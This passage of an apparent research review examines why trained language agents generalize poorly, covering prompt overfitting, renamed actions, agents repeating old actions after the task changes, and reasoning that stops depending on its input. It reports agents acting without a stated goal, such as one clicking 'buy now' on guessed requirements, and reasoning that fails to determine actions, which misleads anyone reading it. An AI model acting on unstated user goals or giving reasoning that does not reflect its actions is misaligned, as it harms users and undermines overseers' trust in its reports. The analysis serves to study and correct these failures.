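| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B |
| Preparation before the main training | 20 steps of RL on WebShop (V1), or supervised training on three environments (V2) | none |
| What the scores measure | complete success only | partial credit in WebShop and BabyAI |
| Action list at every step | in all four environments | in BabyAI only |
| Earlier steps kept in the prompt | only the last one or two in the sample prompts | all |

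V1's brief preparation is still the best explanation for its losses on WebShop. Xi and colleagues' WebShop agent had finished training, and further training on any of four other environments lowered its score by at most 1.4 points. Agents seem to retain a thoroughly practiced skill through later training much better than one they have barely acquired. But this doesn't explain V1's loss on ALFWorld.

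Partial credit could account for some of the gains on WebShop, because an agent can raise its score by buying products that are nearly right, without completing more requests. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld with GRPO and tested it on WebShop, where its score was 13.2 and its success rate 5.7%. When training also taught the model to predict the results of its actions, the score rose to 44.8 but the success rate rose only to 10.8%. Partial credit can't explain the contrast on ALFWorld, however, because both experiments count only complete success there.

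A missing action list can't explain Liu and colleagues' losses either. Their sample prompts show a list in every environment, so an agent that had learned to rely on one could still do so when tested elsewhere. The lists might instead have done harm during training. Chen and Chen showed that ALFWorld's list alone supplies the one fact a fixed script needs at each stop. An agent trained with the list therefore gets less practice at reading descriptions. Xi and colleagues' ALFWorld agents, which reached 92%, weren't given a list at every step and may have had to read more closely. Neither experiment trained agents both with and without the list, so harm from the lists is only a possibility.

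The choice of base model may still well explain why only some results show large losses. The large losses come from Llama, while Wang and colleagues also found little change on ALFWorld and WebShop after training a Qwen model on Sokoban with GRPO. But results vary among Qwen models too. Training on TextCraft lowered the 3B model's average score elsewhere by 0.7 points and raised the 7B model's by 6.7. The most informative next experiment would be to train Llama and Qwen from their original checkpoints with the same prompts and scoring.

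### Do BabyAI agents depend on the action list?

BabyAI training caused the largest loss in Xi and colleagues' experiment, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. They attribute this to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step, which in their sample episode includes "turn left", "go to red ball 1" and "pickup green key 1". They argue that the agent comes to depend on such a list and gets worse at long-range reasoning, then fails to produce valid actions where there is no list.

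The drop in WebShop performance is probably real, since it also appeared when BabyAI was the second training environment. The WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 for the agent trained first on TextCraft, and from 34.3 to 25.7 for the agent trained first on ALFWorld.

But several of their other results don't fit the explanation:

- The 3B model's WebShop score nearly doubled after BabyAI training, from 15.3 to 28.4.
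- The 7B agent improved slightly on ALFWorld and by 5.6 points on TextCraft, although neither shows a list at every step.
- The agent that had first mastered WebShop kept a score of 86.4 there after BabyAI training, still without a list.

A general dependence on lists should have lowered performance in all these cases. Xi and colleagues never varied the list itself, so they couldn't separate its effect from the effects of everything else about BabyAI.

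Students in a 2026 course project trained two Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct agents on BabyAI with GRPO for 300 steps, each with a different prompt. One prompt listed the valid actions at every turn, and the other gave only fixed examples of how to write an action. The students then tested both agents on BabyAI with and without the list, and on ALFWorld with its usual prompt and with a list of valid actions added at every turn.

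| Agent | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 27.3% | 18.8% | 1.3% | – |
| Trained with list | 32.1% | 27.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Trained with examples | 32.3% | 28.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Without the list, the agent trained with it scored 4.8 points lower and the other trained agent scored 4.2 points lower. The untrained model lost 8.5 points, so training with the list had not made the model more dependent on it. The students instead blamed the narrowness of the task. In BabyAI, an agent can usually succeed by going straight to a visible object, while in ALFWorld it has to search, change an object's state and remember what it has done. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to heat an apple but found none in the fridge. It took a potato and repeatedly tried to heat or cool it.

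This is weak evidence about the loss that Xi and colleagues were trying to explain. The students tested a smaller model on ALFWorld, whereas the collapse occurred in the 7B model on WebShop. Their agents gained only 5 points on BabyAI, compared with 24.7 for Xi and colleagues' 3B agent, and may not have trained enough to develop a dependence. The students also trained each version once and tested it on 50 BabyAI tasks, so chance could account for the 5-point gain.

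The ALFWorld results are even weaker evidence. A rate of 1.3% is one game in 80, and the untrained model did no better, so there was almost no room for a loss. For the same reason, the potato episode can't show that BabyAI training caused the mistake. The students reached their own explanation mainly by ruling out the list, without varying the training task. The project's most useful result, from BabyAI without the list, gives some reason to doubt Xi and colleagues' explanation. A stronger test would repeat the comparison with the 7B model and WebShop.

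### Overfitting to the wording of a prompt

Before these experiments, Aissi, Romac and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) that reinforcement learning ties an agent to its prompt, which they called prompt overfitting. They used PPO to train language models on a text version of BabyAI and on TWC-Medium, a game about tidying a house. Most of their experiments used two Flan-T5 models, with 78 and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion.

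Four prompts contained the same information in different formats. The first had labeled lines for the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory. The second put these lines in a different order, the third enclosed each part in tags, and the fourth was written as continuous prose.

Agents trained on the first prompt did well with it but often did much worse with the others. The largest drops in success, of more than 30%, occurred with the prose prompt in the tidying game and the tagged prompt in BabyAI. Two larger models had the same problem in the tidying game.

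| Model, trained on labeled lines | Labeled lines | Reordered lines | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| Llama, 7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

A program chose among the possible actions according to the probability the model gave each one, so misspelled commands can't be the reason. The new wording must have changed which actions the model preferred. In one example, an agent given the tagged prompt went back and forth between two actions four times before solving the task.

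Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of prompts, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. In the smallest model, two different situations described in the same wording had an average similarity of 0.99, while the same situation described in two wordings had 0.38. The values were almost identical before reinforcement learning, so training neither created nor removed this sensitivity to wording, even when the agent trained on all four prompts.

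Their remedy adds a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls together representations of the same situation in different wordings and pushes apart those of different situations. Let *zᵢ(s)* be the representation of situation *s* in wording *i*, and let Δ be the squared distance between two representations. The penalty is then

$$\max\big(\Delta(z_i(s),z_j(s))-\Delta(z_i(s),z_i(s'))+1,\ 0\big)$$

Suppose the squared distance between two wordings of one situation is 4, and the squared distance between two situations in the same wording is 1. The penalty is then 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. It reaches zero only when the first squared distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. The agent still plays with only the first prompt, and the other wordings affect only this penalty.

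The table shows average success over the four prompts.

| Game | Flan-T5 model | No RL | RL on one prompt | RL on four prompts | RL on one prompt, with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 78M | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| Tidying | 780M | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| BabyAI | 78M | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| BabyAI | 780M | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

The contrastive loss uses all four prompts, so the fair comparison is with training on all four. Against that baseline, its benefit is small, and it does worse in one case. The benefit is clearer on a fifth prompt that neither method had used, with new labels, a new order and some added context. In the tidying game, the contrastive loss raised success with this prompt from 77% to 92% for the smallest model, from 80% to 86% for the 780M model and from 66% to 76% for GPT-Neo. Learning that several wordings mean the same thing seems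 to help with a new wording more than practicing with each one does.

### Renamed actions

Later experiments changed the actions as well as the text around them. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments to either synonyms or meaningless symbols. The prompt still described what each action did, and the tasks stayed the same. The trained agents had learned from recorded episodes by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the ALFWorld results, and its renamed columns average the results for synonyms and symbols.

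| Model | Untrained, original names | Untrained, renamed | Trained, original names | Trained, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5% | 6.0% | 30.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5% | 26.0% | 46.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |

Renaming hardly affected the untrained models, so it didn't make the games much harder. The trained agents lost 14 to 24 points, and three of the four scored below the untrained version of the same model. Some kept trying to use the old names. A developer who tested only on the original interface would see an improvement in all four.

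The effect of renaming varied between environments. On BabyAI, the two trained Qwen3 agents' scores changed by less than 5 points on average. On WebShop, the score of AgentLM-14B, an older agent based on Llama 2, fell from 61.2 to about 4 with either synonyms or meaningless symbols. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, also dropped from 36.2 to 1.3 on WebShop with symbols, but synonyms barely affected it. Symbols can therefore make a task harder even for an agent without this training, so the results with synonyms are better evidence of dependence on familiar names.

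Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, propose a remedy similar to Aissi and colleagues', but theirs compares the agent's choices rather than its internal representations. They argue that an agent trained on many interfaces separately can learn a different shortcut for each, so the training only widens the range of interfaces it depends on. Their method first replaces informative tool names with neutral ones such as "function_01". It then makes an altered copy of the interface with new neutral names, a new order and a worse duplicate of every tool, for example one marked as deprecated. A program tracks which tools in the two versions correspond.

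Training penalizes the agent when it chooses differently under the two interfaces. If *p(a)* is the probability of choosing tool *a* under the altered interface and *q(a)* is the probability of choosing its counterpart under the reference interface, the penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose the agent chooses a weather tool with probability 0.9 under the reference interface and otherwise answers without a tool. If the probability drops to 0.5 under the altered interface, the penalty is about 0.51. If it stays at 0.9, the penalty is zero. The ordinary task reward still applies, so an agent can't do well by making the same wrong choice under both interfaces.

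Tajdini and colleagues tested the method mainly on agents that call software tools, using GRPO with two small Qwen models. Interface changes unseen in training reduced accuracy by nearly 25%, and the method recovered 10.5% without lowering accuracy on the original interface. They also applied it to supervised training on WebShop, where it made an agent robust to renamed actions.

The method works only when a program can match each action with an equivalent one. A program can easily replace "take" with "grab" in ALFWorld, but it cannot match actions between ALFWorld and WebShop, because heating a mug has no equivalent in an online shop.

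## Repeating a learned action after the task has changed

The interface experiments changed the wording around a task but not the task itself. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed only the task description and kept the observation, history and action list fixed. An agent that follows its task description should then choose a different action or ask what it is supposed to do. Most of the training in these experiments was supervised fine-tuning, and only Qwen3-4B also went through reinforcement learning. This group is different from the Liu and colleagues who compared four training environments.

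### Acting without a task

In the first test, Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" in 400 states from real episodes. They prompted each model to think and then give either one action or one question for the user. They ran five models, none of which they had trained, ten times on each state. The table shows how often each model gave an action instead of a question about the task.

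| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the context suggested an obvious next step and in 28.9% when a choice was open. For example, an agent that has picked up a cellphone and walked to a closed safe would obviously open the safe next, but an agent that has only picked up the cellphone still has to decide where to take it. Qwen3-8B acted in 99.5% and 95.4% of responses, respectively, so it hardly ever asked in either situation.

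Acting without a stated task can be reasonable. Opening the safe would help with many tasks and do no harm in the others. The history is also evidence about the task, because the agent that produced it was pursuing the real goal. Liu and colleagues removed every explicit copy of the task but left these clues in place, so it is sensible for a model to use them.

Buying a product without knowing what the user wants is harder to defend. In one WebShop state, the last action had selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, assumed the user wanted grey, and clicked "buy now". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of the 960 WebShop responses in which it acted. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge these responses, and it classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details.

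How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Codex-5.1-mini asked 31.8% of the time in one coding program and 10.5% in another. The rates for "xxxx" therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, and could change considerably with another.

Liu and colleagues tested whether failing to ask hurts performance by running complete episodes with faulty task descriptions. In ALFWorld, they shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf", which leaves little to ask about, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, they removed information such as the rule for choosing the final box, and its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. The model could have received the full description by asking a relevant question, but it never asked in 59 of the 62 episodes that it solved with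 the full description and failed with the faulty one.

### Replacing the task with a different one

A meaningless task leaves room for argument about the right response. In the second test, Liu and colleagues therefore substituted a complete new task that made the recorded next action wrong. If the recorded action selects a blue product, for example, the new task might request a red one. They built 458 such cases and replayed each in the environment to confirm that the agent could still complete the new task. Their measure, which they call source-action persistence, is

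$$A=\frac{\text{responses that repeat the recorded action}}{\text{all responses}}$$

They trained seven models on each environment separately, using supervised fine-tuning for 800 updates. The table shows persistence before and after training, in percent.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
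| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 → 15.3 | 0.5 → 7.8 | 6.2 → 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 → 37.9 | 0.2 → 13.3 | 2.3 → 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

In 20 of the 21 pairings of model and environment, the model repeated the old action more often after training. All seven trained models did this most often in ALFWorld. The larger Qwen3-32B ended with higher rates than Qwen3-8B in all three environments. Still, only Ministral in ALFWorld repeated the old action in more than half its responses.

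Part of the rise in persistence may come from ordinary learning, because a model that gets better at producing the recorded actions has more of them to repeat. Persistence alone can't separate this effect from a greater tendency to keep those actions when the task changes. Suppose an untrained model chooses the recorded action in 10% of responses under the original task and 1% under the new one, and training raises these rates to 70% and 14%. Persistence has grown fourteenfold, but the share of recorded actions that survive the change of task has only doubled, from 10% to 20%.

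The test also pairs the history of one task with the description of another, which never happens in normal training. But real users do create such mismatches. In *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark where the user revises the goal partway through a web task, agents often satisfied only part of the requirements.

### The two cellphones

Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow its task if it first had to write the task down. They trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations from GPT-5.4 that restated the task before every action. Persistence still rose between steps 20 and 800 in all three environments.

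In one ALFWorld case, the agent was at drawer 1 holding cellphone 1, and the new task was to put two cellphones in the safe. The trained model restated the task correctly but then put the cellphone in the drawer, repeating the action from the recorded episode. This move fits an action template of taking an object and then placing it, but it ignores the destination given in the task.

A replay confirmed that seven actions would have completed the new task:

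1. Go to the safe.
2. Open it.
3. Put cellphone 1 inside.
4. Go to the shelf.
5. Take cellphone 2.
6. Return to the safe.
7. Put cellphone 2 inside.

The agent could still have recovered by taking cellphone 1 out of the drawer again. Persistence measures only the next action, so a high rate doesn't mean the same share of episodes would fail.

### When the context gives the task away

Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict actions from the context because this often works as well as checking the task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give a mathematical version of this argument for robots that learn from demonstrations. If *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* the action and *v* what the robot sees, then

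$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

Here H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. *I* measures how much of that uncertainty the action removes, so it can't exceed H(ℓ|v). If a scene always comes with the same instruction, H(ℓ|v) is zero, so *I* must be zero, and the robot can't learn to use the instruction from the demonstrations. If ten instructions are equally likely in one scene, *I* can be at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

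Lian and colleagues trained a robot model without instructions, using LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of tasks. In the three sets where each scene has a single task, the model succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a model with instructions. In the fourth set, LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share a scene, and the model succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model with instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already replaced an instruction to pick up the salad dressing with the placeholder "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements.

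A model can still follow its instructions when the task is predictable without them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tests a robot policy with swapped instructions. The policy completed the new task in 97% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal but in at most 1% on LIBERO-Object, where the layout predicts the task. The researchers then retrained a model on LIBERO-Goal with a colored square in every image that identified the task. It still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, because it had already learned to use instructions and didn't need the square.

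At the start of an ALFWorld episode, the room is compatible with many tasks, so the agent needs the task description. By the time it is carrying a clean cloth, few of those tasks still fit the history. The bound therefore suggests that training does the least to teach the agent to use the task description late in an episode. A model may also copy patterns from its history without any such training. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how agents drift from an assigned goal, found that drift increased with the number of earlier examples of off-goal behavior in the context, and that context length mattered less.

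### Attention to the task description

Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models. When a language model produces a token, attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They averaged these weights from the tokens of the response to the tokens of the task:

$$T=\operatorname{mean}_{q,k,m,h}\ \alpha_{m,h}(q,k)$$

Here α is the attention weight from response token *q* to task token *k* in head *h* of layer *m*. Every checkpoint processed the same 500 prompts and responses per environment, so changes in *T* can't come from differences in what the model wrote. On average over the seven models, attention to the task fell during training and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, attention to the task was lower in most heads at the end of training than at the start.

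Liu and colleagues go too far in writing that this directly shows a reduced reliance on the task. As they acknowledge elsewhere, later tokens can carry information about the task, so a model can use that information without attending to the description itself. For example, if the reasoning restates the task, the action can draw on the restatement. An attention weight also multiplies a vector of information from the token, and training changes both the weight and the vector. If the weight halves while the vector triples in length, the token contributes more than before.

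Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) showed that in older recurrent networks, very different weights could produce effectively the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that finding such alternatives doesn't prove the original weights meaningless, and proposed stricter tests. The decline in attention therefore fits the persistence results, but can't by itself establish that the agent neglects the task.

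Changing a model's internal activations and observing its output gives better evidence of what causes its behavior. Wulff (2026) did this with two robot models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction or a changed direction, but comparatively little to a rephrased instruction or one that named an absent object.

### Training with a second task

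Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the recorded response, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token. When the prompt contains the original task, a model that checks the task and a model that relies only on the rest of the context can reach the same average, so the loss does not favor the model that checks the task.

The difference appears when the task changes. Liu and colleagues' remedy, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), swaps in one of the ten training tasks with the most similar wording and computes *L*ₙ, the same average for the same response under the new task. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the ratio is

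$$\rho=\frac{L_n}{L_o}$$

A model that ignores the task has a ratio of 1, because the response is equally likely under both tasks. A higher ratio means that the response fits the original task better. No single target suits every example, since some actions are right for both tasks. TPNLL therefore compares each ratio with ρ₀, its value before training, and penalizes only a fall:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\big(0,\ \log\rho_{0,i}-\log\rho_i\big),\qquad \lambda=0.3$$

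*B* is the number of examples in the batch. Suppose that before training *L*ₒ is 1.0 and *L*ₙ is 1.5, so ρ₀ is 1.5. Later *L*ₒ has dropped to 0.20 and *L*ₙ to 0.24, so the ratio is 1.2. The penalty is log 1.5 − log 1.2, about 0.22, and the weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.07. If *L*ₙ had dropped only to 0.30, the ratio would still be 1.5 and the penalty would be zero. Margin Hinge, an alternative that Liu and colleagues also tested, uses a fixed gap of 0.5, so *L*ₙ would have to be at least 0.70.

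TPNLL has a possible loophole because the averages cover the whole response, including the reasoning. If a response restates its task, the restatement alone makes the response unlikely under another task. The ratio could then stay high even if the action ignored the task, as the action did with the two cellphones. TPNLL still lowered Qwen3-8B's persistence compared with ordinary supervised training.

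It also raised success on new kinds of task. Liu and colleagues held out Cool & Place and Pick Two & Place in ALFWorld, one task type per topic in ScienceWorld, and 30% of the product categories in WebShop. The table shows success on these tasks, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give averages across the three environments.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | Qwen3-8B, WebShop | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-14B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
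|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 54.9% | 25.4% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 47.1% | 36.8% |
| Margin Hinge | 58.6% | 30.9% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| TPNLL | 59.4% | 32.3% | 51.0% | 47.6% | 52.6% | 40.1% |

The improvement for Qwen3-8B is about 5 points on average. It is clearest in ScienceWorld. The 4.5-point gain in ALFWorld could be chance, because ordinary training varied by a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. The gain depends on choosing similar tasks for the comparison. With randomly chosen tasks, success in ScienceWorld was 24.7%, no better than with ordinary training. The model is probably already unlikely to give a response about cellphones when the task is about lettuce, so it has little to learn from the contrast.

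### Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates in each environment and repeated the replacement test. They also tried a reinforcement-learning version of their remedy, which copies 30% of the responses with a negative advantage, each into a prompt with a similar but different task, and makes them less likely there too.

| Environment | Persistence before RL | Persistence after GRPO | Persistence with remedy | Held-out success, GRPO | Held-out success, with remedy |
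|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.37% | 12.55% | 8.57% | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.48% | 2.56% | 1.12% | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| WebShop | 10.00% | 34.77% | 28.37% | 70.4% | 74.5% |

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prevent the problem. After supervised training, the same model's persistence was lower than after reinforcement learning in WebShop (8.6%) but higher in ALFWorld (21.1%) and ScienceWorld (10.2%). The two kinds of training used different data and numbers of updates, so these figures don't establish which leads to more persistence. As in supervised training, attention to the task fell and attention to the observation rose.

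The WebShop agent had the highest persistence of the three, although GRPO agents in WebShop succeeded on 70.4% of tasks in unfamiliar product categories. Ordinary tests on new tasks can miss this weakness because the agent produces its own history while pursuing the current task, so the history seldom conflicts with the task.

The remedy helped most in ALFWorld, where success rose by 12.7 points. The 4.4-point gain in ScienceWorld is less certain because the standard deviation between runs was 4.9 points. A response that failed at one task may be right for another, so the method will sometimes discourage a correct action. A control that added the same number of negative examples without changing their tasks would show how much of the gain comes from the contrast between tasks.

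### Remembered tool order

An agent can also keep following an old order of actions after the rules of its environment change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO, to answer questions about places in Beijing by calling software tools. To find a place's phone number from its name, the agent had to look up the place's coordinates and then use them to get the number.

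In one test, Lv and colleagues reversed these dependencies. A name now led directly to a phone number, and the tool descriptions stated the new order. In another, they kept the order but changed a rule. A tool that had returned half the adult ticket price now returned a tenth of it, so an agent asked for the original price had to multiply by ten instead of two. They also changed the fraction for child tickets from a fifth to a tenth.

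| Agent | Normal | Order reversed | Adult price rule changed | Child price rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.3% | 20.2% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Supervised, 600 steps | 81.6% | 15.1% | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| Supervised, 800 steps | 82.3% | 39.7% | 68.9% | 76.5% |
| GRPO, 280 steps | 91.4% | 43.6% | 92.3% | 92.6% |

Both fully trained agents lost more than half their accuracy when the order changed. Lv and colleagues found that the agents often assumed the old order even though the descriptions contradicted it. At 600 steps, the supervised agent did worse than the untrained model. Over the next 200 steps, its accuracy on the changed order rose by almost 25 points while its normal accuracy hardly changed, so the exact figures for a single checkpoint are weak evidence.

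The GRPO agent handled the changed price rules well, but the supervised agent scored up to 13 points lower under them. In one example, the tool returned 18.8, and the supervised agent correctly wrote that the original price was 18.8/0.1 = 188, but gave 94 as its answer. That answer matches the old child factor of 0.2, although Lv and colleagues attribute it to the old adult factor of 0.5, which would have given 37.6. Either way, the agent stated the new rule and then failed to apply it, much as Qwen3-8B did with the cellphones.

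The GRPO agent also adapted better than the supervised agent to other local changes. In one test, a familiar ticket tool no longer returned prices, according to its description, and a new tool returned them instead. The GRPO agent scored 64.3% and the supervised agent 40.8%. Lv and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning penalizes an agent for ignoring feedback, while supervised demonstrations show only actions that worked, which could explain the better local adaptation. But the order of the tools never changed in training, so neither method gave the agent a reason to check it.

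Lv and colleagues' remedy for supervised training, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, alters 30% of the training data by renaming tools, inserting unexpected feedback and adding errors that the agent can only respond to by giving up. None of these changes reverses the order of the tools, yet the reported loss from reversal shrank from 28.0 to 9.8 points. The size of the benefit is doubtful because in their detailed results they list the loss without the remedy as 42.6 points, not 28.0.

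## Reasoning that stops depending on the input or steering the action

The supervised agent in Lv and colleagues' experiment wrote down the new price rule correctly and then gave an answer that ignored it. Its reasoning matched the input but didn't determine its answer. An agent can also go wrong earlier, by writing much the same reasoning whatever input it gets. Success rates don't reveal either failure, and both mislead anyone who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it acted.

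### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a kind of repetitive reasoning that they call the Echo Trap. They used PPO and GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on Sokoban, WebShop, FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole) and a betting game called Bandit. In Bandit, the agent chooses between two options, Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always pays 0.15, while Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for a higher average of 0.25.

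Before training, the agent speculated about what the names might mean, such as that a phoenix suggests speed and creativity. By step 150, its sample responses all said in nearly the same words that it would pick Dragon, and gave no real reason. Wang and colleagues argue that training had rewarded one pattern of reasoning until the agent stopped trying others. Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and later collapsed, while performance on WebShop kept improving.

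A fixed sentence does no harm in Bandit, because Dragon is always the better choice. Sokoban is a better test because every board needs its own plan. The average reasoning text there shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, and an agent trained without reasoning succeeded about as often (20.7%) as one trained with it (21.5%). Wang and colleagues also found episodes that earned high rewards although the reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there, so training reinforced that reasoning along with the moves.

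A drop in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task was an early warning of collapse. During PPO training on FrozenLake, the standard deviation fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed around step 90. A small spread can also occur because the agent has learned to solve every game. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards helped. With PPO on FrozenLake, removing the least varied quarter of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and removing half prevented it.

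### Varied text that ignores the input

Repetition like the Bandit agent's is easy to detect because its text hardly varies. In *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up with the same first author, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied a version that is harder to notice, which they call template collapse. The reasoning still varies from sample to sample, but it no longer depends on the input. The term applies to the reasoning text and not the actions, so an agent could show template collapse without following an action template, or follow an action template without showing template collapse.

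Their definition uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Let *X* be everything the agent has in front of it before it reasons, and *Z* the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy, *H*(*Z*|*X*), measures how much the reasoning varies when the agent receives the same input repeatedly. The mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Z*), measures how much information the reasoning carries about the input. In the following invented example, four Sokoban boards are equally likely, and the agent chooses at random among the texts available for each.

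| State of the reasoning | Texts the agent writes | Variety on one board | Dependence on the board | Total variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | four per board, none shared | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Compressed | one per board, none shared | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Template collapse | the same four for every board | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Template collapse, more phrasings | the same eight for every board | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
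| Low-entropy collapse | one text for every board | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Developers often monitor entropy to check that training is stable, and they usually measure how much the agent's reasoning varies for a single input. In the example, this entropy stays at 2 bits when diverse reasoning turns into template collapse, and it rises to 3 bits if the agent learns more ways of phrasing the same generic remarks. It falls to zero when the agent settles on one good text per board, which may just mean that the agent has become confident. Developers therefore can't tell from stable entropy whether the agent is still responding to its input.

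### A test with four prompts

Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of every possible text, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test instead. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work by Wang, Gui and colleagues, describes each piece of reasoning as a search query for the prompt it came from.

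With a batch of four prompts, the test works as follows:

1. The agent writes reasoning for boards A, B, C and D.
2. The model calculates how probable each text would have been under each of the four boards, which gives 16 scores.
3. Each text is matched with the board that gives it the highest score.
4. The result is the share of texts matched with their true source.

These invented scores are log-probabilities, so numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

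| Reasoning written for | Score under A | Score under B | Score under C | Score under D | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | −40 | −52 | −55 | −50 | A |
| Board B | −51 | −42 | −49 | −54 | B |
| Board C | −53 | −48 | −41 | −50 | C |
| Board D | −47 | −53 | −51 | −49 | A |

Three of the four matches are correct, so the accuracy is 75%. If the agent wrote the same generic remarks for every board, the four scores in each row would be nearly equal and the best match would be decided by chance. The accuracy would then be about 25%, or 1/*P* for a batch of *P* prompts. Wang and colleagues used eight prompts per batch in their main experiments, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

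They also calculate a continuous version, which subtracts the score a text gets from an average over all the prompts from its score under the true one:

$$\log p(Z_i\mid X_i)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(Z_i\mid X_j)\Big)$$

For the text written for board A, the difference is almost exactly log 4, or 1.39. No text can score higher with four prompts, because the average always includes the true prompt. Under complete template collapse, the difference is zero. Wang and colleagues then divide by the length of the text and rescale the result so that values can be compared across training.

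Both versions use episodes that training has already produced and need no second model. But a high score only shows that the reasoning can be matched to its input. An agent that copied the box's coordinates into its reasoning and then ignored them would still score high. On later turns, the input also includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so repeated phrases could identify the episode even if the agent ignored the board. A low score can be harmless if several inputs in the batch call for the same reasoning.

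### Low reward variance as a cause

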